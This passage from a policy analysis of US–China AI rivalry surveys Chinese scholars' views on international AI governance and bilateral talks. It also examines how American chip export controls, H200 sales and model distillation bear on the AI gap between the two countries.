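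Severity is even harder to measure independently, because rivalry affects how governments judge it. Qi describes the United States as relatively relaxed about data security. But in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, partly because officials feared Chinese access to users' data. They saw the same kind of data as more dangerous when a rival might obtain it. If hostility makes a risk seem more severe, severity can't fully explain why the two countries are hostile.

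Dong Ting of Tsinghua University wrote in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that experts keep identifying shared risks at conferences. The competition continues anyway, and Dong suggested that defining the risks may have become part of it, as countries and companies promote the accounts that suit them. Even for the planned US–China incident channel, the alert threshold was still unclear in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

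A simpler explanation may account for much of the table: whether the danger comes from the technology or from the rival matters more than how easily anyone can identify it. In the nuclear case, the two governments fear a technical failure that would hurt them both, so they can work together to prevent it. In the race over language models, each mainly fears the other's success, and neither will help the other get ahead. Qi never says which hidden fault in a language model drives the race, and his evidence is mostly about American ambitions and Chinese progress.

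### Would better testing help?

Qi thinks countries racing over a severe, hidden risk may begin to cooperate once they can identify it better. This implies that better tests of AI models would make US–China cooperation more likely. The two governments seem willing to work together on testing. In November 2026 Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not suggest that this would end the competition, and in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

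Better tests reduce mistrust only if both sides know the results and believe them. If a Chinese laboratory found that its model could break into power grids and Beijing kept this secret, China could identify the risk but Washington would be as uncertain as before. If Beijing disclosed the result, Washington would learn about both a danger and a weapon, because a test of hacking ability measures both. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommend safety talks partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has a reason to disclose little about its test results.

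Sharing methods is easier than sharing results. A better way to check whether a model obeys instructions could help both countries without revealing how capable either's best model is. In 2026, Qi himself proposed a similarly limited exchange of testing practices and some information about the safety of algorithms. He also wrote that recognizing common risks is not enough to stop the cycle of suspicion. In an ordinary security dilemma, each side arms only to protect what it has. Qi considers the military AI race worse because both countries also hope the new technology will change the balance in their favor.

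Views on how severe AI risks are may be changing faster than the tests for identifying them. In September 2026, Xiao saw the two countries beginning to agree that AI safety matters, and noted that the heads of leading laboratories in both were speaking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Xiao found this encouraging, but Qi's table gives some reason for caution, because agreement that a risk is severe leads to joint prevention only if the risk is also easy to identify. If both governments became convinced that advanced models were extremely dangerous before anyone could test them reliably, the table would predict a faster race.

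## Rivalry as an obstacle to international rules: the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies

Qi's framework deals with two governments at a time. Scholars at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies have written more about rules meant for every country and how the US–China rivalry hinders them.

### A contest of data and algorithms

In a 2018 article, Feng Shuai and Zhou Yiqi expected strategy between states to become a contest of data and algorithms. They named two patterns, first-mover advantage and data–algorithm competition.

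A government that uses AI to predict how a rival will respond to sanctions has a first-mover advantage if the rival still relies on officials reading reports. It can compare more options and act sooner, and each round gives it data for correcting its predictions. The rival then has to catch up with a system that keeps improving. Once both have such systems, owning one is no longer an advantage in itself. They are then in data–algorithm competition, where the outcome depends on whose data describe the situation better and whose algorithms make better use of them.

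Both patterns are obstacles to international rules. A government that believes in first-mover advantage will not want to wait for a treaty, and one that competes through its data and algorithms will not want inspectors to see them.

The forecast left out compute, which turned out to be the input Washington could restrict most easily. When Feng described the competition again in 2026, he began with chips and chipmaking equipment.

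### The 2023 report on international rules

Feng and Zhou wrote the institute's October 2023 report on international AI rules with five others, including Lu Chuanying and Tian Li of Peking University. They found that most existing rules were voluntary or indirect, but that governments had already begun a race to regulate. They thought this race gave China an opportunity to move first in writing international rules, which extends the idea of first-mover advantage from technology to law.

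They saw the United Nations taking on a larger role. In June 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres backed an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in July the Security Council held its first meeting on AI. They took these steps as a sign that the UN wanted to go beyond principles and build a regulator with more binding powers.

Meanwhile, in their account, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands were trying to monopolize rule-making, and Washington was spreading its domestic rules through groups of allies and partners. It used NATO and AUKUS for defense, the Quad (with Japan, India and Australia) and a council with the European Union for technical standards, and the Summits for Democracy for values. The authors complained that in such "small circles" Washington listens selectively to partners who agree with it and takes their approval as proof that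 it is right.

Developing countries had little influence, which the report attributed to their late start in AI and their own lack of motivation and awareness. This is blunt criticism of countries that China hopes to represent.

The authors sorted international rules into five fields:

| Field | Purpose of the rules | Some of the report's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Keep AI consistent with human values and interests | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which 193 member states accepted; the EU's AI Act, then still a draft; a Chinese position paper of 2022 |
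| International security | Limit military uses and protect nuclear sites | The Red Cross's call for limits on autonomous weapons; an IAEA project in which 13 countries work on computer security at nuclear facilities |
| Technical safety | Set standards for algorithms, data and the settings in which people use AI | International standards for AI terms and machine learning systems; a telecommunications standard led by China Telecom |
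| Innovation | Help the technology develop | National AI plans of the United States, Japan, South Korea and China |
| Social development | Spread the benefits and deal with effects on jobs and schools | A UN alliance for AI in manufacturing; a World Bank study of higher education |

The innovation row contains hardly any international rules, since a national plan to fund research binds nobody abroad. The row on technical safety is more promising. It includes calls for effective supervision of AI throughout its development and use, methods of explaining how a model reaches its decisions, and tests of dangerous capabilities. American and British safety researchers were asking for much the same in 2023, so the two sides agreed on much of the technical substance even while their governments argued over who should write the rules.

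### The role the report gives China

According to the report, governance should remove obstacles to AI as well as prevent harm, and rules should not sacrifice technical progress or industry. The report therefore counts innovation and social development as fields for international rules. Many developing countries are more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, so an agenda limited to safety would offer them little.

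The report recommended that China work mainly through the UN, coordinate the positions of developing countries, and help them adopt AI, starting with promising markets such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East. It also recommended that Chinese technology companies join international talks, on the grounds that they know the risks best. Its most ambitious proposal was a legally binding ban, by 2026, on the use of fully autonomous weapons.

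It also recommended "AI stability" dialogues with the United States and Britain, to find common ground and prevent miscalculation. It called stable relations between the great powers a basic guarantee for the whole program. So the institute's preference for wider rules never excluded bilateral talks, and partly depended on them.

The complaint about Western monopoly is harder to accept because the authors also told China to compete for the leading role in making the rules. They could answer that every country has a seat at the UN, whereas the United States chooses the members of its groups. This difference is real, but the UN also suits China, which can expect support there from many developing countries.

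The two conferences that the report criticized were less exclusive than it suggested. The report questioned how inclusive the February 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague was, because the Dutch organizers had invited more than 80 countries but not Russia. Yet a few pages later it cited the summit's joint statement, signed by China, the United States and dozens of others, as evidence that agreement was possible. It also dismissed Britain's upcoming AI safety summit as an attempt to secure joint leadership with the United States. A month later, China attended that summit at Bletchley and signed its declaration.

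Wang Tianchan, one of the report's junior authors, soon afterwards described the relationship with the United States more warmly. In 2024, he told visiting Americans at a program the institute co-sponsored that the two countries shared an interest in AI safety and could exchange knowledge across governments and research institutions, according to Sixth Tone's *Experts Push for Joint US-China Action on Climate and AI*. He said the United States had vast data resources and advanced algorithms, while China had experience in commercial uses. Wang Jisi's team had counted data as a Chinese strength, so accounts differ even on how the two countries are supposed to complement each other.

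### Feng and Su in 2026

By May 2026 Feng thought that international governance had fallen far behind the technology. He named fast technical change, growing military threats and competition between the great powers as three causes of disruption. AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, had spread from software into robots, cars and health care. Armies had built language models into their command systems, cutting the time between finding a target and striking it, and had used drone swarms and robotic dogs in combat. China, the United States and the EU were developing separate systems of governance without real convergence, and the UN was making slow progress.

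This diagnosis differs from the one in 2023, when Feng and his co-authors put much of the blame on exclusive Western groups. Fast technical change would be a problem even if China and the United States were friends, because negotiators take years to agree on a text while developers release new models every few months. The gap between American and European rules is also hard to blame on China, since the EU chose to legislate and the United States chose not to. Feng does not say how much each cause contributes, so his talk supports the claim that rivalry is an obstacle, but not that it is the main one.

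The record on autonomous weapons supports his view of the UN. Governments have discussed such weapons there since 2014, but the ban that the 2023 report called for by 2026 was far from ready when he spoke.

In an essay for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Su Liuqiang described what each government wanted from the May 2026 summit in Beijing. He summed up Trump's aims as "three Bs": beef, Boeing and beans. Washington also wanted assured supplies of rare earths and continued help against fentanyl. Beijing's aims were "three Ts": trade, technology and Taiwan. On technology, it hoped for looser export controls.

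Su expected no comprehensive bargain, because China could grant most of the American requests but Washington seemed unlikely to meet China's main ones. He based this largely on American domestic politics. In April a bipartisan group in Congress had introduced the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Even if Trump welcomed Chinese investment, opposition at home would make any promise hard to keep. The chip rule of November 2026 fits Su's view that summits would not stop American technological decoupling.

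Su did not mention AI as a subject for talks, but it became one when the two presidents agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue. His list of aims shows why AI was easy to miss. It included beef and aircraft, which one side sells to the other, so both can count what they gained. A rule on AI risk protects both sides, but neither leader can present it at home as a sale. Such a rule is possible even when a trade bargain is not, because neither side has to give up what it values most.

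The institute's scholars seem to have published little on export controls in 2025 and 2026. Feng gave them one sentence in his talk, saying that Washington uses controls and entity lists to impose a blockade while China speeds up work on its own chips and adapts its models to run on them. Su gave the controls a few lines. The institute's published work includes nothing as detailed as Fudan's study of American controls, but its scholars may well have written more on the subject for officials than for the public, since the institute works mainly for party and government.

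### Lu Chuanying at Tongji University

Lu Chuanying wrote more about American policy after leaving the institute for Tongji. In an October 2025 study with the English title *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, he and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there, argued that Washington's aim had changed from staying ahead of China to making the gap permanent. They wrote that the Biden administration's "small yard" of restrictions had become a large one with deep walls, covering finance, computing power and talent as well as named companies. They noted that the Entity List had 3,163 entries by late September 2025, many of them Chinese.

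They explained the change partly by the uncertainty of AI. Companies were spending enormous sums without knowing whether they would earn the money back, so officials feared that early regulation would stop them from trying. Opponents of regulation, such as David Sacks, the White House's head of AI policy, had gained influence. Chinese companies had also shown, with DeepSeek's R1, that they could nearly match the best American models with far less computing power.

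As a result, Lu and Cai Yue argued, the Trump administration put competition ahead of safety and repealed Biden's main order on AI. They added that the White House budget office had kept some requirements for managing risk, so the policy was less extreme than the administration's speeches. Their article contains errors, such as attributing a February 2024 purchasing rule to the Trump administration, although Biden was president at the time.

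Their account of the damage to international rules goes further than Feng's. They wrote that American policy had turned the UN into something like a battlefield, making coordination harder. Other countries felt pressure to choose a side, and companies had to prepare separate products and supply chains for each side. The article cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that making chips locally would raise their cost by 35 to 65 percent. It also names Israel, South Korea and Russia among the countries that had pressed ahead with intelligent weapons.

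Lu and Cai Yue thought these pressures had caused talks on autonomous weapons to collapse, and wrote that negotiations formally ended in 2024. In fact, the UN's group of governmental experts met again in 2025, although it had still not produced a treaty.

China responded by offering developing countries open-weight models, training and data centers, and by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization. Lu and Cai Yue described this approach as open and inclusive, but also as existing alongside a closed, American-led system. If the two systems do end up side by side, there would be two sets of rules, with China's the broader one, and the countries caught between them would still have to choose.

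### Four fields, four kinds of relationship

As a remedy, the article proposed the scheme compared earlier with Qi's. This scheme takes a different approach to each of four areas: basic research, risk research, civilian uses and security. The abstract sets out the scheme, but the article isn't organized around it, so some parts are much fuller than others.

Lu and Cai Yue give the most detail on security. They propose red lines on deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-run attacks, and a hotline like those of the Cold War. For research on risk, they suggest compatible methods for evaluating safety and testing models, so that the two countries' standards do not diverge. They say almost nothing about how the two countries' civilian industries would complement each other.

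The weakest proposal is for joint basic research on generative AI and brain-inspired computing, intended as an "academic bridge" that could ease political hostility. But commercial and military competition is fiercest in generative AI, and American officials would probably regard such a project as a transfer of technology. Joint research on how to test models would be easier to defend.

Lu and Cai Yue expected the split between the two ecosystems to worsen in the short term. They expected a world with several centers and little coordination to follow, with a chance to rebuild cooperation only in the long term, as incidents accumulated. They thought agreement between the two governments would be extremely difficult under Trump and placed more hope in universities and companies. Seven months later the two presidents agreed to start official talks, so the forecast was too pessimistic on this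 point, though it may still prove right about how much such talks can achieve.

### Two paths to general AI

In his chapter of the June 2026 Tsinghua report by Xiao and colleagues, Lu compared how the two countries are pursuing artificial general intelligence. He began with two common views of how to achieve it, that researchers must first understand intelligence better and that companies can approach it by enlarging today's models. Lu objected that both leave governments a minor role. Nobody knows which method will work, when it will succeed or what it will do to society, and he thought markets alone could not bear that much uncertainty for so long.

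The United States follows what Lu called a "model-centric path". It concentrates money, chips and data in a few large companies and hopes that their models will set the world's standards. He thought this was the better way to achieve quick breakthroughs. The danger is that it may commit the whole country to one method, with little room to change course if that method stalls.

According to Lu, China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path". The government builds computing networks, opens factories and public services to AI, and coordinates the ministries involved, so that the technology spreads widely through the economy. Its strategic documents do not use the term AGI. This path is steadier, but coordination takes a lot of resources and no one can predict when breakthroughs will come. Lu refused to rank the two paths and called each a rational response to its country's circumstances.

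His comparison describes government policy better than it describes companies. Xiao found laboratory leaders talking openly about AGI, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Some Chinese laboratories therefore seem to have the same goal as the American ones.

The two paths Lu described would plausibly give the two governments different priorities for international rules, though Lu did not address this. A country that depends on a few powerful models will want to protect them from copying and control who uses them, while one that wants AI in every factory, at home and abroad, will care more about access and common technical standards. Zhang, in *AI Competition Is Becoming a Competition Over Governance*, sees such a split in recent disputes over access to models and over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. On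 this view, the rules are partly about the rivalry itself, so negotiators cannot simply set it aside.

### Should the two powers agree first?

The institute's scholars and Lu both prefer rules that include many countries, and so does Beijing. In the title of his speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable system" of global AI governance. Such a system needs US participation, but Washington has been moving away from it. By June 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December, the international network of such institutes had also dropped the word "safety" from its name.

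This is a good reason for the two powers to start on their own. Most of the strongest models come from their companies, so an agreement between them would cover much of the danger at once, while a UN treaty without them would cover very little. Two governments can also discuss things that neither would reveal in front of a hundred others. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, wrote in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection that the risks are so high that Beijing and Washington must engage on them. She wanted their militaries to explain how they are building AI into their nuclear forces, so that the promise of human control matches what they do.

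Official talks have restarted. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American teams discussed AI in September 2026. A week later, the American side said that the two countries had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). But the bilateral route is not reliably faster than the UN, because the two governments had previously gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. When relations worsen, talks between two countries can stop altogether, while a larger forum can keep meeting.

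The argument against a bilateral deal is that it would exclude other countries. The 2023 report had already criticized the fact that developing countries can usually only accept standards written by richer ones. A Chinese–American agreement could repeat this, with China now among the countries writing the standards. For example, an agreement to limit who may train the most capable models would reduce a danger but also protect the two powers' lead, and governments in India or Brazil would have reason to suspect that protecting this lead was a motive.

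Excluding other countries also creates practical problems. A bilateral rule would not bind a French laboratory, or a company in the Gulf that adapts an open-weight model for cyberattacks. Lu and Cai Yue wanted the EU, Japan and India to help with ethical principles, coordination and standards. Some of these governments also have leverage through the chip supply chain.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed a way between the two. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, he suggested that China and the United States take their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. He denied that this would amount to a "G2", in which two countries jointly lead the world. But in his essay for the National Committee's collection, he conceded that in practice the two would set the agenda together. Countries that joined later would be accepting a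 principle they had no part in choosing.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows a strength and a weakness of this approach. American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts in 1967, and nearly every country eventually joined. But the treaty lets only five of its members have nuclear weapons, and India has always refused to sign because it considers this discriminatory. AI would be harder to control this way because anyone can copy a model's files, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

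Sun's order makes sense for nuclear command, where a handful of governments control all the weapons and the principle requires nothing of other countries. It would also suit tests of the most advanced models, as long as a few American and Chinese companies build them. It fits technical standards less well, because the countries that have to buy and use the products need a say before the design is fixed. Autonomous weapons are even harder to settle between two countries, because Israel, South Korea and Russia could keep building them if China and the United States gave them up.

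## Do chip controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

Much of these scholars' advice to Beijing depends on how American export controls affect Chinese AI. In 2022 Wang Jisi's team expected a technological separation to harm both countries, and probably China more, and they evidently thought the harm would last. In his English summary, Wang wrote that decoupling had a "tremendous impact" on Chinese information technology and that breakthroughs in basics such as lithography might be unrealistic in the near term. He expected the United States to remain the leading scientific power for some time.

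Younger researchers at Fudan are more optimistic. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (May 2026), a study by three research assistants at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, emphasizes growing sales of Chinese chips and the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models.

Cai Cuihong is more cautious. She warned Guancha.cn in August 2026 that American pressure would not automatically strengthen Chinese AI. She expected costs to rise in the short term and companies to have a stronger reason to replace American products in the medium term. In the long term, the technology ecosystem might change shape and China's capability might leap forward, but only after a long process. Her short-term forecast is close to Wang's, and the eventual leap is what the optimists hope for, so much of the disagreement is about timing.

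A calculation with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose that without controls China would have 100 units of compute today, growing by 50 percent a year. With controls it has only 60, but Chinese chipmakers expand faster because they no longer have to compete with Nvidia, and compute grows by 75 percent a year. China then returns to the level it would otherwise have reached after t years, where

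60 × 1.75ᵗ = 100 × 1.5ᵗ

China would take about 3.3 years to catch up with where it would have been without the controls. If the controls raise growth only to 60 percent, catching up takes almost eight years, and if they don't raise it at all, China never catches up. The dispute is therefore about how much compute China loses at first, how much faster its own supply grows as a result, and how much the early years matter. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 could accept that the controls will strengthen Chinese chipmakers later and still think them worthwhile.

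### What happened to the H200 sales

In January 2026 Washington began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, which let Beijing choose between American chips and its own.

According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, by the Beijing summit in May. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia or its distributors, but Nvidia had not delivered any when the researchers wrote.

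The Fudan researchers gave several reasons for Beijing's caution. The American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears that someone might tamper with them or install a backdoor. The rules also gave the American government a share of the revenue, which Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes as a 25 percent tariff. The researchers thought accepting these terms could mean letting the United States profit from every Chinese data center and recognizing its authority over the supply chain. They also thought China was unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a supply it considered unstable when its own chipmakers were starting to produce at scale.

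As he left Beijing, Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The researchers objected that American officials were confusing effect with cause, because Washington's own conditions and procedures had made the deals uncertain.

Beijing soon relented a little. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each company had to explain how many chips it wanted and why, and total approvals might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Coco Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of compute for training while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

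The American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers. Regulators told the companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

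Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, in a story AsiaOne ran as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The reason could have been the new export rules Washington had issued the day before or, if the Hong Kong figure is right, the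 many Nvidia chips waiting at the border.

Two days later, a US House committee published the licensing records. They show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Washington had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four Chinese buyers the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies.

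The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. Prices reported by Reuters imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip including the rest of the machine. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would have bought fewer than 140,000 chips. Earlier sales can't explain much of the difference, because Kessler had said in July that hardly any chips had arrived. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the stock. Nvidia's figure is more reliable because the company gave it to its investors, and it is consistent with deliveries in the tens of thousands.

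Trump was largely right about the immediate obstacle, whatever the size of the stockpile. The chips waiting in Hong Kong had presumably met the American conditions but lacked Beijing's permission. The Fudan researchers may still be right that those conditions made Beijing reluctant. But the instruction to keep the chips offshore to help Chinese manufacturers suggests that Beijing would have limited imports even on better terms. The researchers' doubt that China would accept "conditional approval" in place of normal trade has held up well.

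### What Chinese companies wanted

Chinese companies were much keener on American chips than their government was. By the end of October, according to AsiaOne, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. Soaring demand for AI and both governments' restrictions helped raise these prices, but buyers would not pay them if an equally good Chinese product were available.

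ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the American rules. At list price, the orders came to over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's H200 sales to China in the quarter. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing could still intervene. But companies that had largely stopped relying on American chips would be unlikely to plan to spend so much on them.

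The officials seem to have wanted companies to train models on the H200 and run them on Chinese chips. This is a sensible way to use a limited supply, because training requires thousands of fast chips working closely together, while a company can answer its customers' questions on many smaller groups of slower ones. This division also gives Chinese manufacturers a large and growing market. ByteDance's 10,000 H200s would be enough for the training run in the earlier example, but its developers would also need chips for experiments and for larger models.

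Nvidia can afford to lose its sales to China. It reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, more than double that of a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of it. According to the Fudan study, China's share of the company's revenue had already fallen from over 20 percent to about 5 percent. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a "disservice to our country". Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company now excludes Chinese data center sales from its forecast.

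In 2025 Cai and Wang Biye predicted that the controls would make American firms lose markets and money. Nvidia did lose most of its Chinese market, but customers elsewhere bought so many chips that the loss barely shows in its accounts. The controls could still hurt Nvidia later if Chinese manufacturers grow strong at home and then compete with it abroad.

### Chips, compute, money and models

The usual figures on the AI gap measure very different things:

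| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' share of AI chip shipments in China, 2025 (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance) | More than 41 percent | How powerful each chip is |
| Share of computing capacity (Caixin Global, March 2026) | United States 75 percent, China 15 percent | Systems whose owners do not disclose them |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 (Stanford's AI Index) | About 23 times as much in the United States | Government money |
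| Notable AI models released in 2025 (Stanford's AI Index) | United States 50, China 30 | How good or widely used each model is |
| Best model on the Arena benchmark, March 2026 (Stanford's AI Index) | United States ahead by 2.7 percent | Long and difficult tasks |
| Kimi K3 compared with American models, summer 2026 (its developer, as Cai reports) | Behind the strongest closed models | The size of the gap |

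The 41 percent share is the best evidence of substitution, but the Fudan researchers don't name its source. A market share can also rise just because foreign companies sell less. If Chinese companies sell 400,000 chips and foreign companies sell 600,000, the Chinese share is 40 percent. If Washington then blocks 400,000 of the foreign chips, the Chinese share rises to 67 percent, even though Chinese companies sell no more chips and the country gets less computing power than before. Showing that the controls speed up self-reliance would require data on the total computing power of the chips that Chinese factories produce and how fast it is growing.

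The researchers also mention that DeepSeek-V4 is compatible with several Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend. This means users can run the finished model on these chips, but it does not show that DeepSeek could have trained the model without Nvidia's.

The compute figures in Caixin Global match those that Epoch AI, an American research group, published in 2025 from a dataset of large AI supercomputers. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their machines, so China's share could be higher, though it would have to be several times higher to close a gap of five to one.

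In November 2026, Reuters wrote that Chinese alternatives had yet to match Nvidia's H200 chip. By then Nvidia had replaced the H200's generation with Blackwell and begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. On this evidence, Chinese chipmakers were still more than two generations behind the best American product.

Cai warned against reading too much into the investment figure. The Stanford report counts only private money, so it leaves out Chinese government funds and public spending on infrastructure. The true gap must be smaller than 23 to one, though the report does not estimate it. Investment also does not measure output, because a company with cheaper engineers and electricity can do more with the same amount.

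The Arena figure is the one that optimists like best. Arena shows users two answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer, then turns millions of votes into ratings, much as chess players receive ratings from their games. The 2.7 percent appears to be a difference between two such ratings. The best models scored about 1,500 in early 2026, so the gap would be about 40 points. By the usual formula, the probability that a user prefers the higher-rated model is

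1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56

So users would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. The gap is small, but many of the votes concern everyday questions that both models can answer well. A model that is slightly better in conversation may be much better at a programming task that takes many hours.

Cai thought Kimi K3, a more recent open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, showed that the chip restrictions had failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier. But she acknowledged that the model's own technical report places it behind the strongest closed American models. That admission is credible because a developer has little reason to understate its own product. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar judgment in January, when he said leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". Scott Bessent, by contrast, called China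 "substantially behind" in May. Both descriptions can be true, because a few months is a substantial lead when developers release stronger models every few weeks.

The figures show a large American lead in chips, compute and private money, and a small one in models. People who think the controls have failed will emphasize the small gap in models. Defenders of the controls have an explanation for how a country with a fraction of the compute could come so surprisingly close.

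### The case for the controls

On May 14, during the Beijing summit, Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. According to the Fudan study, Anthropic argued that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models. It warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to only a few months through loopholes in the export controls, compute rented abroad and large-scale distillation. On this view, the controls work where officials enforce them, and the gap in models is small because Chinese laboratories get around them.

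Distillation makes this plausible. Learning to make a model solve hard problems takes many expensive experiments. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers still needs chips, but it avoids many of the failed experiments. The White House made the same complaint before the summit, in a memorandum accusing foreign actors, principally based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models.

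If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distillation, the gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence of whether chip controls work, because the Chinese results also depend partly on American chips. A company that mainly copies also struggles to take the lead because it has to wait for a better model to learn from. But no one has published a measurement of how much Chinese progress comes from distillation. DeepSeek and others have published efficient methods of their own, which American laboratories also learn from, and the Fudan researchers cite Hassabis's praise for Chinese engineering.

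Renting compute abroad weakens the controls more directly, because a Chinese company can train on the newest Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center without importing any. The November 2026 limit on rented compute addresses this. If Anthropic's argument is right, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, once existing contracts expire.

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit if they had fewer chips, while Nvidia, which argues the opposite, would benefit if they bought more. Cai made the same point about American companies in general, saying that their views on China largely follow their business models. The arguments have to be judged on their merits, and the evidence on prices supports Anthropic's more than Nvidia's, because the H200's price in China would not have tripled if Chinese chips were nearly as good.

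Cai herself accepts part of the case. She thinks AI competition is moving from scarcity toward diffusion, where how widely a model spreads matters more than a brief lead in performance. She argues that more pressure from Washington on Chinese models could bring about what it most fears, a contest between open-source ecosystems instead of a race to catch up with closed American models. But she also says that chips and compute remain scarce and strategic even though models spread easily, which implies that Washington has chosen to control one of the few parts of AI that it can.

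The most serious objection is that the controls may restrict China's access to advanced compute in the short term but speed up its domestic supply chain in the medium to long term, as a Brookings Institution report cited by the Fudan researchers found. This is close to Cai's sequence, and it comes from a Washington think tank with no reason to favor Beijing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry, telling NBC News after the summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could reverse engineer it. Both arguments assume that Chinese engineers will eventually master the technology, but they differ on whether selling chips or withholding them would make that happen sooner.

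### Two-way decoupling

Wang forecast a "two-way decoupling" in which the United States would withhold what China needed most and sell the rest, while China worked to replace American products in general. That forecast can now be checked against four years of events.

His prediction about American policy has only partly come true. Blackwell chips remain off limits and the weaker RTX cards are on sale, much as his "precision decoupling" and "precision coupling" would suggest. The H200 does not fit the prediction, because Washington approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of these chips when China could not make them for itself.

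The Chinese half of Wang's prediction has come true, but not in the way he described. He wrote of independent Chinese innovation, which suggests that American goods would lose their market as Chinese ones improved. Instead, Beijing limited imports of an Nvidia chip that Chinese companies wanted and Chinese factories could not match. It evidently decided that if companies could buy Nvidia's chips, they would never buy enough Chinese ones for those to improve. Any government that protects a young industry makes this bet. The limits left Chinese laboratories with less compute in 2026 than Washington was willing to let them have, so Beijing itself caused some of that year's slowing.

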